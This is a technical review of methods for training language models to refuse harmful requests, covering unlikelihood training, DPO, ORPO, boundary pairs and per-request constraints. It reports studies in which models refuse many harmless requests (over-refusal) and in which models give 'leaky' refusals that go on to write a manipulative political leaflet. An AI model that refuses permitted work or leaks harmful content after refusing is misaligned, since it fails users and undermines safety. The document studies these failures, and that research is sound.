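Unlike recovery examples, a penalty in the loss can mark a leaking reply as worse than a clean one. Three methods could provide this penalty. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens that the developer marks as unwanted. DPO compares a chosen reply with a rejected one, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds such a comparison to ordinary SFT.

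### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed their penalty to stop models repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the most likely token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their loss adds a second term to the usual one. For a target token $y$ and an unwanted token $c$ in the same context, it is

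$$\ell = -\log p_y - \alpha \log(1 - p_c)$$

The second term is zero when $c$ has no chance of appearing and grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches one. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. A step of size 1 changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_c = -(1+\alpha)\,p_c, \qquad \Delta z_v = \mathbb{1}[v = y] - p_v\left(1 - \frac{\alpha\,p_c}{1-p_c}\right) \text{ for every other token } v$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[v = y]$ is 1 when $v$ is the target token $y$ and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, one SFT step after the refusal sentence lowered the probability of "However" from 0.30 to 0.184. If the developer also marks "However" as unwanted and sets $\alpha$ to 1, the same step lowers it to 0.116.

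But "However" can also introduce permitted help, so a developer might instead apply the penalty further on, to the words of the leaflet.

Penalising the words in the leaflet can make the model more likely to write a slightly different one. Suppose that, partway through, the model gives "homes" a probability of 0.80, "houses" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. With $\alpha$ at 1 and no target in that context, one step lowers "homes" to 0.52 and raises "houses" to 0.39.

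Welleck and colleagues protect fluent text by keeping the ordinary loss on the true next token and never marking that token as unwanted. In another version of their method, the model writes its own continuations and training penalises the repeats in them, while half the updates are ordinary ones. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially. A refusal version could sample the assistant's own leaks in the same way, and so reach contexts that nobody would think to write down. However, a person or a model would have to judge where each leak begins, whereas software can find repeated phrases mechanically.

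### DPO and ORPO

For a request $x$ with a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The frozen reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the model as SFT left it, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model can move from it (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026, *Similar Models Learn Differently*). Each step raises the log probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight $w = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

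That weight makes the updates smaller as the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.0007 once the gap has grown by 50. The loss depends only on this gap, so it doesn't prevent the probability of the chosen reply from falling.

ORPO does without a reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference losses, gives its loss as

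$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P^+ - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{P^+}{1-P^+} - \log\frac{P^-}{1-P^-}\right), \qquad P = p_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

$P$ is the geometric mean of a reply's token probabilities, so a long reply doesn't score badly just for being long. The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen reply, averaged over its tokens. The second term compares odds. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4, because the event is four times as likely to happen as not.

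Hong and colleagues chose odds because a plain ratio of probabilities suppresses the rejected reply too harshly when training combines it with SFT. The case where $P^+$ is 0.8 and $P^-$ is 0.4 supports this. A ratio of probabilities inside the logistic function pushes the chosen reply's log probability up and the rejected reply's down by the same amount, 0.33. A ratio of odds pushes the chosen reply's up by 0.71 and the rejected reply's down by only 0.24.

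The table compares the pushes on a rejected token in a context that only the rejected reply reaches. For ORPO, $v$ is $\lambda$ times the logistic function of the negative log odds ratio, divided by $|y^-|(1-P^-)$.

| Penalty | Fall in the logit of a token with probability $p$ | At $p = 0.95$ | At $p = 0.01$ | What protects fluent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | $\alpha p$ | $0.95\alpha$ | $0.01\alpha$ | SFT on the true text, and a push that fades as the token becomes rare |
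| DPO | $w(1-p)$ | $0.05w$ | $0.99w$ | A weight that shrinks as the margin over the reference model grows |
| ORPO | $v(1-p)$ | $0.05v$ | $0.99v$ | SFT on the chosen reply, and a weight that shrinks as the odds ratio grows |

Unlikelihood training therefore penalises high-probability words most strongly, while DPO and ORPO put the strongest penalty on words that already have low probability. In a leaflet that the model can write fluently, most words have high probability.

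Long rejected replies make this worse. If DPO lowered the log probability of each token in a 200-token leaflet by 0.25, the gap would grow by 50 and the weight would fall almost to zero. But a token that had a probability of 0.95 would still have 0.74, so a model that always picked the most likely token would often write the same leaflet. ORPO divides the reply's log probability by its length, so the gradient on each token of a long leak is small from the start.

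### What a pair trains when both replies refuse

Suppose the chosen reply is the clean refusal $r$ followed by the end marker $e$, and the rejected reply is the same refusal followed by a bridge $b$ (such as "However, a leaflet of that kind would read as follows"), the leaflet $\ell$ and the end marker. As with the backtracking pairs, the shared opening cancels: $\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$ is part of the log probability of both replies, and the same holds for the reference model. What remains is

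$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(e \mid x, r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(e \mid x, r)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(b, \ell, e \mid x, r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b, \ell, e \mid x, r)}\right]$$

All of the signal therefore falls on the choice between stopping and going on, and on what the model writes if it goes on.

Preference data more often pairs a refusal with a reply that complies immediately. Those two replies differ from the first word, so the pair trains other parts of the reply. The table shows the direct change in each logit in units of $w$, assuming the model has a 50% chance of starting the leaflet after "However".

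| Context | Clean refusal against refusal with leaflet | Clean refusal against immediate leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | None | First word of the refusal +1, first word of the leaflet −1 |
| After the refusal sentence | End marker +1, "However" −1 | End marker +0.40, "However" −0.30, everything else −0.10 |
| After "However" | First word of the bridge's path to the leaflet −0.50 | None |
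| Inside a leaflet with no refusal before it | None | Words of the leaflet pushed down |

After the refusal sentence, the conventional pair has the same effect as an SFT example. It affects the opening most and doesn't train anything that comes after "However". It does train the text of a leaflet that starts immediately, but a leaflet that follows a refusal has a different context.

The shared-refusal pair doesn't directly raise the probability of refusing, so a model that opens with a refusal only 20% of the time needs other training to refuse more often. The pair also depends on scoring the end marker. If a recipe leaves the marker out, the chosen reply is just $r$, which cancels completely, and the loss only penalises the leak without specifying what should replace it.

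Pairs can also separate good uses of "However" from bad ones. If the chosen reply continues "However, I can set out the main arguments" and the rejected one continues "However, a leaflet of that kind", then "However" cancels too, and the first difference is between "I" and "a". Pairs can also cover a slogan hidden in an explanation, where a recovery example wouldn't work because the reply has no point at which to turn back. The chosen reply explains that the message would exploit pensioners' fears, and the rejected reply gives the same explanation with the slogan in it.

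### How a growing margin can hide a failure

DPO rewards a wider gap, and a gap can widen while both replies become less likely. Suppose training changes the probabilities after the refusal sentence as follows:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| End of reply | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "However" | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Training has made the end marker ten times as likely as "However", up from twice as likely, so the log of their ratio has risen by $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. The assistant now stops less often, despite the improvement in this measure. If "However" and every other continuation each lead to the leaflet half the time, the leak rate has risen from 20% to 25%, because the new leaks use a phrase that no training pair listed.

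This happens because the logits share parameters. A model computes each logit as the inner product of a vector for the token, $W_v$, and a vector for the context, $h$. Training on this pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{However}}$, which also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way. If every logit moved independently, the DPO step at this point would raise the logit of the end marker, lower that of "However" and leave the rest unchanged, so the end marker's probability would have to rise.

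Two-dimensional vectors are enough to reproduce the table. Let $W_{\text{end}} = (1, 0)$, $W_{\text{However}} = (1, -1)$ and $W_{\text{else}} = (0, 1.05)$, with $h = (2.52, 0.69)$. Training moves $h$ in the direction $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $W_{\text{end}}$, so the end marker's logit stays the same. The logit of "However" falls and the third logit rises. The probability of stopping climbs to 0.63 and then drops, reaching 0.50 when $h$ has moved 1.61.

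Plain SFT on the end marker would give this change a loss 0.18 higher. If each token is treated as a whole reply, the change would lower ORPO's loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.91, because ORPO's SFT term counts against it. In unlikelihood training with "However" as the unwanted token, the change would lower the loss if $\alpha$ were above about 0.6. So a term for the chosen reply discourages the change only if it has enough weight relative to the penalty.

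### When training to refuse made models comply

Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the fall in the chosen reply's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is benign if the probability moves to replies that are just as good and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long replies or large datasets, so they tested the simplest case they could, using one prompt containing a statement and one-word replies in which the model agrees or disagrees.

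Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place. The harmful shifts tended to occur when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings. Subtracting one such word's vector from the other's removes much of what they share, which for "No" and "Never" includes the part that means "no".

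The refusal experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, a judge model labelled them, and refusals were ranked above other replies. When both replies were of the same kind, a reward model, which scores reply quality, chose between them. Both replies were refusals for over 70% of the requests.

After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. These models were trained only to refuse, so the drop was not a side effect of training them to be more helpful. The mechanism resembles the gradient overlap described earlier, which can also make rejected replies more likely under SFT.

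These are small models from 2024, and a lower refusal rate doesn't by itself measure how harmful the new replies were. But Razin and colleagues show cases in which a model gave two refusals before training and complied afterwards. Their result is strong evidence that refusals can get worse while the DPO loss on refusal data falls, though the size of the effect will depend on the preference pairs.

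To find the pairs responsible, they score how similar the two replies are inside the model. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up the context vectors $h$ at every position of each reply. Call the sums $S^+$ and $S^-$:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

Three models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On a general preference dataset, ranking the groups by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the chosen replies fell. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so a pair isn't dangerous merely because its replies share many words.

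The score does raise a concern about pairs that share a refusal. A clean refusal and a leaking one pass through the same contexts up to the end of the refusal sentence, so $S^- = S^+ + S_{\text{leak}}$, where the last term covers the contexts inside the leak. Substituting this gives

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S_{\text{leak}} \rangle$$

Razin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the inner products between context vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on their general dataset. If the same holds for leaks, the score is positive and grows with the length of the leak. The pair that places the DPO signal most precisely may therefore also put the clean refusal at risk. Their theory, which treats the context vectors as freely adjustable, predicts this, but they did not measure it.

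One response is to cut off the rejected reply soon after the leak begins. This would keep the score down and prevent many small changes across a long leaflet from using up the margin. The cut reply should have no end marker, or training would penalise the model for stopping early in a leak.

Their own remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. The pairs with high scores tended to contain two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

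Adding an SFT term to DPO also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Replacing the models' own replies with hand-labelled ones from a varied set of models prevented the drop too. A developer with only a few hundred leak pairs would have very few left after discarding 95% of them, so the SFT term may be the more practical choice.

Preference pairs unrelated to refusing can also weaken refusals. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro trained two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in the text used at the end of pre-training. Both went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse, and then DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. After DPO, the share of harmful requests they refused fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version whose pre-training ended with web text, and by 24.0 in the version whose pre-training ended with safety text. The study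 counted refusals with a phrase list, but a separate classifier gave the same label for 97–99% of replies. Leak pairs added before a DPO stage aimed at general quality may therefore not keep their effect.

### Comparisons on refusal data

Several 2026 studies compare SFT with preference training on refusals. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests in Hausa, a West African language. One version used 3,000 human-corrected examples, and another added 7,000 unedited machine translations. The table shows results on 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The quality score (0 to 1) covers the language of the replies to harmful requests.

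| Training | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| Then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

DPO cut false refusals sharply, but the judge rated 94–95% of the resulting refusals as low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when. But DPO may have just undone much of what SFT taught, since the models after DPO are close to the original on all three measures. The original model also refused few harmless requests and wrote poor Hausa, with 96.2% of its refusals rated low quality.

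Every version refused all 500 harmful requests, including the original model, which often couldn't write enough Hausa to comply. The study therefore can't show whether DPO made refusals safer. It is also a poor test of displacement, because a model that can barely write harmful Hausa would keep a perfect score even if its inclination to refuse had weakened. This could explain why refusals didn't drop even though the 7,000 extra pairs mostly contained two safe replies, as in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

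In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested models that start with a better command of Arabic. They first tuned each model on a mix of refusals and ordinary answers, then trained it with DPO on 20,000 pairs. Half of the pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. The other half ranked a helpful answer to a harmless request above a refusal, which adds a contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

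| Model | Harmless requests refused, SFT → DPO | Harmful requests refused, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

DPO did not make any of the four models refuse both more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Three models became less likely to refuse requests of either kind, and one became more likely. ALLaM's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by four percentage points, with almost no drop in its refusals of harmless ones. In another DPO setup, two Llama runs with differently ordered data files refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless requests. Training reshuffled the data anyway, so the order may not explain the difference, but a method with such unstable results needs repeated runs.

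Zbib and colleagues also had people read 300 replies in full. Among the replies to harmful requests, 44 were not effective refusals, and 9 of those were mixed or leaky refusals. The sample came from several models and settings and wasn't designed to estimate a leak rate, but it confirms that mixed or leaky refusals occur in models that nobody had deliberately damaged. A count of refusals alone wouldn't identify them. None of the DPO pairs targeted them, since the harmful pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer.

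*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports the most favourable results for an explicit penalty. It compares SFT, SFT on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and ORPO on three base models. Each cell below gives the harmful-response rate on 2,000 adversarial requests, then the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless ones.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
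|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO produced fewer harmful responses and less over-refusal than plain SFT in all three models, although reducing one usually increases the other. Reasoning did little to reduce harmful responses on this test, but it reduced over-refusal in every model, and in two of them by more than ORPO did. If these gains were independent, combining reasoning with a penalty would be attractive, but Nguyen and colleagues leave that to future work.

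The training data wasn't fully matched, although the paper describes it that way. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety requests. ORPO needs rejected replies, so its set of 11,179 prompts was built by matching the safety requests with the larger dataset they came from. The gain may therefore come partly from different data. ORPO also includes SFT on the chosen replies, so isolating the effect of the penalty would require a comparison with SFT on exactly those replies.

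### Where SFT did as well without a penalty

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for code completion in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*. The model has to fill a gap in a code editor, given the text before and after it. Each training pair contains the developer's real code as the chosen completion and a plausible mistake by a stronger model, such as a call to a method that doesn't exist, as the rejected one. SFT trained on only the chosen completions from about 100,000 pairs, while DPO and ORPO used both completions.

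The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model reproduced the real code exactly on a test of such mistakes. The last column gives the scores after cutting each completion to the right number of lines.

| Training | Exact matches | Exact matches after cutting |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| DPO | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| ORPO | 62.4% | 62.4% |

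The 0.7-point difference between SFT and ORPO is within sampling error for 1,950 test cases, so the rejected completions added nothing measurable on this test. DPO left the model far worse than it started. The pattern was the same for a 3-billion-parameter model, where DPO scored 13.3% and SFT scored 58.7%.

Erfanian and colleagues attribute the DPO failure to completions that run past the end of the gap. If DPO damages a model's ability to stop, that would be a serious problem for pairs designed to teach stopping after a refusal. But cutting the extra lines raised the DPO score by only 1.6 points, so most of the failure must have another cause, unless the extra text was usually on the last correct line, where the cut wouldn't remove it. Likelihood displacement is another plausible cause, because the mistakes typically change one name in otherwise correct code, which makes the two completions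 very similar. A poor choice of $\beta$ or learning rate could also push a model below its starting point.

They also suggest that SFT did well because they had selected examples with hard mistakes, but they didn't use the difficulty score for their main training set. In a separate test with 5,000 examples per group, training on the examples whose mistakes fooled the most judge models gave 37.7% exact matches, compared with 32.7% for the easiest examples. Choosing harder examples helps when data is scarce, but it can't explain the main result. The simpler explanation is that 100,000 correct completions, each ending where the gap ends, were enough to teach the model both what to write and where to stop.

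In the code task, the developer's line is the one correct completion, and the test measures whether the model reproduces it. A model that does so has avoided every possible mistake. Refusal training has no equivalent, because a refusal is one of many acceptable replies, and the civics assistant can write it word for word and still add the leaflet. The code results suggest that SFT on clean refusals that end with a scored end marker should do much to prevent this. However, it does not train the model on replies that have already continued past the refusal. A rejected leak provides that training, which the chosen reply cannot.

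## Paired requests on both sides of the boundary

A preference pair holds the request fixed and contrasts two replies. Developers can also contrast two requests, each with its own correct reply. Let $x_H$ be a request to refuse, with refusal $r$, and $x_A$ an allowed request, with answer $a$. SFT on the two has the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x_H) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x_A)$$

A feature that both requests share can't predict which reply to give, so a model can fit both examples only by using something that differs between them. This contrast comes from how the requests are paired, since no term in the loss compares the two replies or marks either as wrong.

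A boundary pair changes the meaning of a request enough to change the decision. A wording pair changes the words but keeps the meaning, so the decision should stay the same. Here is one of each for the civics assistant:

| Pair | First request | Second request | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | "Write a leaflet for pensioners that plays on their fear of losing their homes, so that they vote against Measure 4." | "Write a leaflet for pensioners that explains how Measure 4 would change their property tax." | Refuse, answer |
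| Wording | The same leaflet request | "My bowling club is all homeowners over 65. Draft something that makes Measure 4 feel like losing the house." | Refuse, refuse |

Neither kind of pair is enough alone. A model can handle this wording pair perfectly by refusing everything. It can handle the boundary pair perfectly by refusing whenever the word "fear" appears, but then it writes the message for the bowling club.

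### What an answered neighbour does to a shortcut

In the earlier toy model, refusal-only training gave equal weight to the topic, the word "persuade" and harmful intent. Now add the question about the campaigns' arguments, which lacks the intent, with an answer as its target. If $P_L$ is the probability of refusing the leaflet and $P_Q$ the probability of refusing the question, each step changes the weights in these proportions:

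$$\Delta a_{\text{topic}} = \Delta a_{\text{word}} \propto (1-P_L) - P_Q, \qquad \Delta a_{\text{intent}} \propto 1-P_L$$

At first the model refuses neither request, and all three weights rise together. Once it starts to refuse the question, the topic and word weights stop rising and then fall, while the intent weight keeps growing. With small steps, the refusal rate on the question climbs to about a quarter before it drops. When the leaflet's score reaches 5, the topic and word weights are each about −0.4 and the intent weight is about 9.8.

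This works so well because intent is the only feature in the toy model that differs between the two requests. But the leaflet request is also a command, while the answered request is a question. If the model has a fourth feature for commands, the weights on that feature and on intent grow at the same rate and both end at 4.8.

| Request | Refusals only | With the answered question | The same, if the model also detects commands |
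|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet to persuade pensioners (refuse) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Leaflet to inform pensioners (refuse) | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Question about the campaigns' arguments (answer) | 88% | 1% | 1% |
| Notice about polling hours (answer) | 27% | 1% | 62% |

In the last column, the assistant refuses to write a harmless notice because it has partly learned to refuse commands. The boundary pair in the first table avoids this problem because both requests are commands to write a leaflet for pensioners. The two requests in a good pair therefore differ only in the feature that should determine whether the assistant refuses.

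*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of work on contrast sets, which are allowed requests that resemble ones a model should refuse. Lu and colleagues say it adds such requests, with answers, to the training data. Its benchmark, CoCoNot, includes 379 of them, which Brahman and colleagues expanded from handwritten seeds with GPT-4 and then checked with both models and people. The three refusal-trained models that Lu and colleagues tested already answered 87–94% of these requests, so CoCoNot is of limited use for comparing newer methods.

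### A boundary inside political requests

López-Ávila and colleagues ran the most detailed test of boundary pairs, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their policy required the model to refuse requests for manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion but answer other political requests.

A generator first broke politics into subtopics and points of intent, then wrote harmful requests in the voices of 38 personas. It also varied their length, because generation without length control produces too many short prompts. Qwen3-8B wrote the refusals itself, with an added instruction to refuse, and the WildGuard classifier checked them. After one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. Dropping these requests might remove the hardest examples. Up to four rounds of retries with firmer instructions reduced the number to 79 (0.20%). An alternative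 that takes less compute attached a general refusal from another request.

The generator turned each harmful training request into a pair of new ones about the same event or institution. One was for something the policy forbids, and the other was for facts, description, history or explanation. The generator aimed for a clear violation 40% of the time, a borderline one 40% of the time and a mixture the remaining 20%. For testing, the researchers applied the same process to requests from an earlier version of the pipeline, which gave 1,539 pairs. They had not fully checked these for near-duplicates of the training data.

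Harmful requests used the ordinary SFT loss, which the study calls cross-entropy. Benign requests used a different loss, the forward KL divergence from the frozen original model to the one in training:

$$L_{\text{benign}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{benign}}}{\partial z_{t,v}} = p_\theta(v) - p_{\text{ref}}(v)$$

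SFT raises the probability of each word in the written answer. The KL term pulls the probability of every possible word back towards its value in the original model, so it is zero until other training changes the model. Suppose the original model begins a refusal to the campaigns question with probability 0.02, and refusal training raises that to 0.88. The KL term then pushes down the logit of the refusal's first word with a gradient of 0.86, the difference between the two probabilities. But it can't remove a needless refusal that the original model already makes, because its target is the original model's probabilities.

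The study's main results come from three separate comparisons, each after four passes through the training data:

| Change in training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only, with retries | Political requests correctly refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| | Safe XSTest requests refused | 2.00% | 74.00% |
| | Unsafe replies on three general harm benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Benign halves of boundary pairs added | Benign halves of held-out pairs refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
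| | Harmful halves of held-out pairs refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| External benign replies replaced by the model's own | Safe XSTest requests refused | 15.20% | 5.20% |

Refusal-only training on politics almost eliminated unsafe replies on unrelated subjects, but the same model also refused three-quarters of XSTest's safe requests, which makes the generalisation less impressive. López-Ávila and colleagues say that the two effects are inseparable.

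Adding the benign halves made the model much better at distinguishing benign requests from harmful ones. Of the 1,539 benign requests, it refused about 507 before and 64 after. Of the harmful ones, it refused about 1,414 before and 1,350 after, or roughly 64 fewer. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 requests near the boundary were harmful, needless refusals would fall from about 3,261 to 412 and missed refusals would rise from about 8 to 12. A developer who considers one propaganda leaflet far worse than a needless refusal might still object.

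The pairs about politics also evidently taught the models little about harmless requests on other subjects. In a comparison after twelve passes, adding boundary data to a mix that already included general answered examples cut needless refusals on the held-out pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left XSTest over-refusal at 13.2%. In a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, needless refusals fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest over-refusal rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Its correct refusals also fell, from 85.3% to 81.0%.

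The study also built another set of 11,955 benign requests that use alarming words in safe contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive games. This set reduced over-refusal on XSTest. Its effect on harmful replies is less clear, because they fell according to the paper's text but rose according to a figure caption.

Most of the broad safety gain also disappeared once the data included enough answered requests. After twelve passes, refusal-only models gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of general harmful requests and refused 70% of safe XSTest requests, averaged over two runs. Models trained with general answers and boundary data gave unsafe replies to 19.0% of the harmful requests and refused 9.0% of the safe ones. The two recipes also differed in how they repaired missing refusals, but a gap this large suggests that much of the original gain was indiscriminate refusal. A developer who wants a model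 to refuse harmful requests outside politics probably has to include such requests in the training data.

The last comparison in the table replaces benign replies from SafeChain, an existing safety dataset, with Qwen3-8B's own replies to almost the same requests. This cut over-refusal by ten percentage points, and by 20.8 (25.20% to 4.40%) in runs with the less resource-intensive repair for missing refusals. It also modestly increased unsafe replies.

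The source of the replies could matter because the KL loss compares the two models only in the contexts that the written reply provides, and a model's own replies provide contexts it is likely to reach. However, the new replies, unlike the external ones, had also passed WildGuard's check. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the datasets aren't perfectly matched, so the comparison can't isolate either cause. A related comparison favours the source as the explanation, since verifying boundary replies that the model had written itself brought no significant further improvement.

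### Benign data made from the refusals themselves

Xue and colleagues used simpler boundary pairs. They trained the model to answer the refusal triggers, which are their harmless rewrites of its training requests. They had only 248 of these answered examples, which they compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The table gives results for their Llama 3 8B model. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that sound alarming, and Koala contains ordinary ones.

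| Answered examples | Koala requests refused | School maths problems refused | OR-Bench-Hard requests refused | SORRY-Bench harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 from Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched rewrites | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better than a set almost ninety times as large, though the model still refused many more harmless requests than before training. The improvement on maths is the most surprising result, since a rewritten request about opening a filing cabinet has little to do with arithmetic. One possible reason is that Alpaca requests differ from the harmful ones in style as well as content, so a model could learn to answer only requests that look like Alpaca and refuse the rest, including maths problems. Matched rewrites share the style of the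 harmful requests, so the model can't use style to decide which to refuse.

Xue and colleagues also tested how close the match has to be. When they trained on looser rewrites, which could drop one element of the original, the refusal rate on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. When the rewrites could drop any number of elements, it reached 60.3%, about the same as with Alpaca. The share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 8.0% to around 4%. The close match therefore accounts for most of the reduction in refusals of ordinary requests, but also for some of the missed refusals on SORRY-Bench.

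### Separating requests before refusal training

Before any refusal training, Lu and colleagues tried to change how a model represents requests, whereas answered examples change what it writes. They wanted to reduce the gradient similarity that makes refusals spread from toxic requests to harmless ones that sound alarming.

Contrastive refinement first trains the model on 250 safe requests from XSTest and 500 toxic ones, without any replies. A loss at a middle layer pulls the activations of requests from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, acting more strongly on pairs that are hard to distinguish. The later layers stay frozen during this stage. The model then undergoes ordinary SFT on refusals and general instructions.

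The theoretical argument connects activations to gradients. Let $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ be the activations for two requests, and let $K(x',x)$ measure how much training on $x$ changes the model's predictions for $x'$. With the later layers frozen and some smoothness assumptions,

$$\lVert K(x',x) \rVert \le c\, h_{x'}^{\top} Q\, h_x + \Delta$$

where $c$ is a constant, $Q$ weights the directions in activation space and $\Delta$ is a small error. Pushing the activations apart lowers this ceiling on how far refusals can spread. The ceiling could fall without the spread itself falling, but Lu and colleagues also measured a substantial drop in gradient similarity. They used XSTest requests for that measurement, the same collection they had trained on.

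OR-Bench is a fairer test of the method than XSTest for the same reason. Each cell below gives the share of harmless OR-Bench requests the model answered, then the share of harmful requests it replied to safely.

| Model | Refusal training | With answered XSTest requests added | With contrastive refinement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
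| Llama-3-8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

The model in the middle column was trained on the same XSTest requests as ordinary examples, so the gain comes from how contrastive refinement uses them, not just from having them. But those 250 requests would have made up little more than 1% of the SFT data, and a larger or better-matched set might have had more effect. Contrastive refinement also lowered Llama's accuracy on a science quiz from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred the refined model's replies to those of the ordinary refusal-trained model only 46% of the time.

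### A separate limit for every request

All the losses so far are averages. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each request instead. Training keeps the model close to a helpful reference model on ordinary requests, subject to

$$p_\theta(r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \ \text{ for every unsafe } x, \qquad p_\theta(r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \ \text{ for every safe } x$$

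Here $r$ is a stock refusal. Suppose $\varepsilon_U$ is 0.9 and the model always refuses nine of ten leaflet requests but always writes the leaflet for the tenth. The average refusal probability is 0.9, which satisfies a limit on the average, but the tenth request violates its own limit. To enforce the individual limits, training gives each request its own weight, which grows as long as the model violates that request's limit. An average constraint has only one weight for all requests.

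Hounie and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It refused 100% of held-out unsafe requests, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With the other methods, reaching the same refusal rate reduced the win rate by 9%. Among the 5% of test requests with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average constraint.

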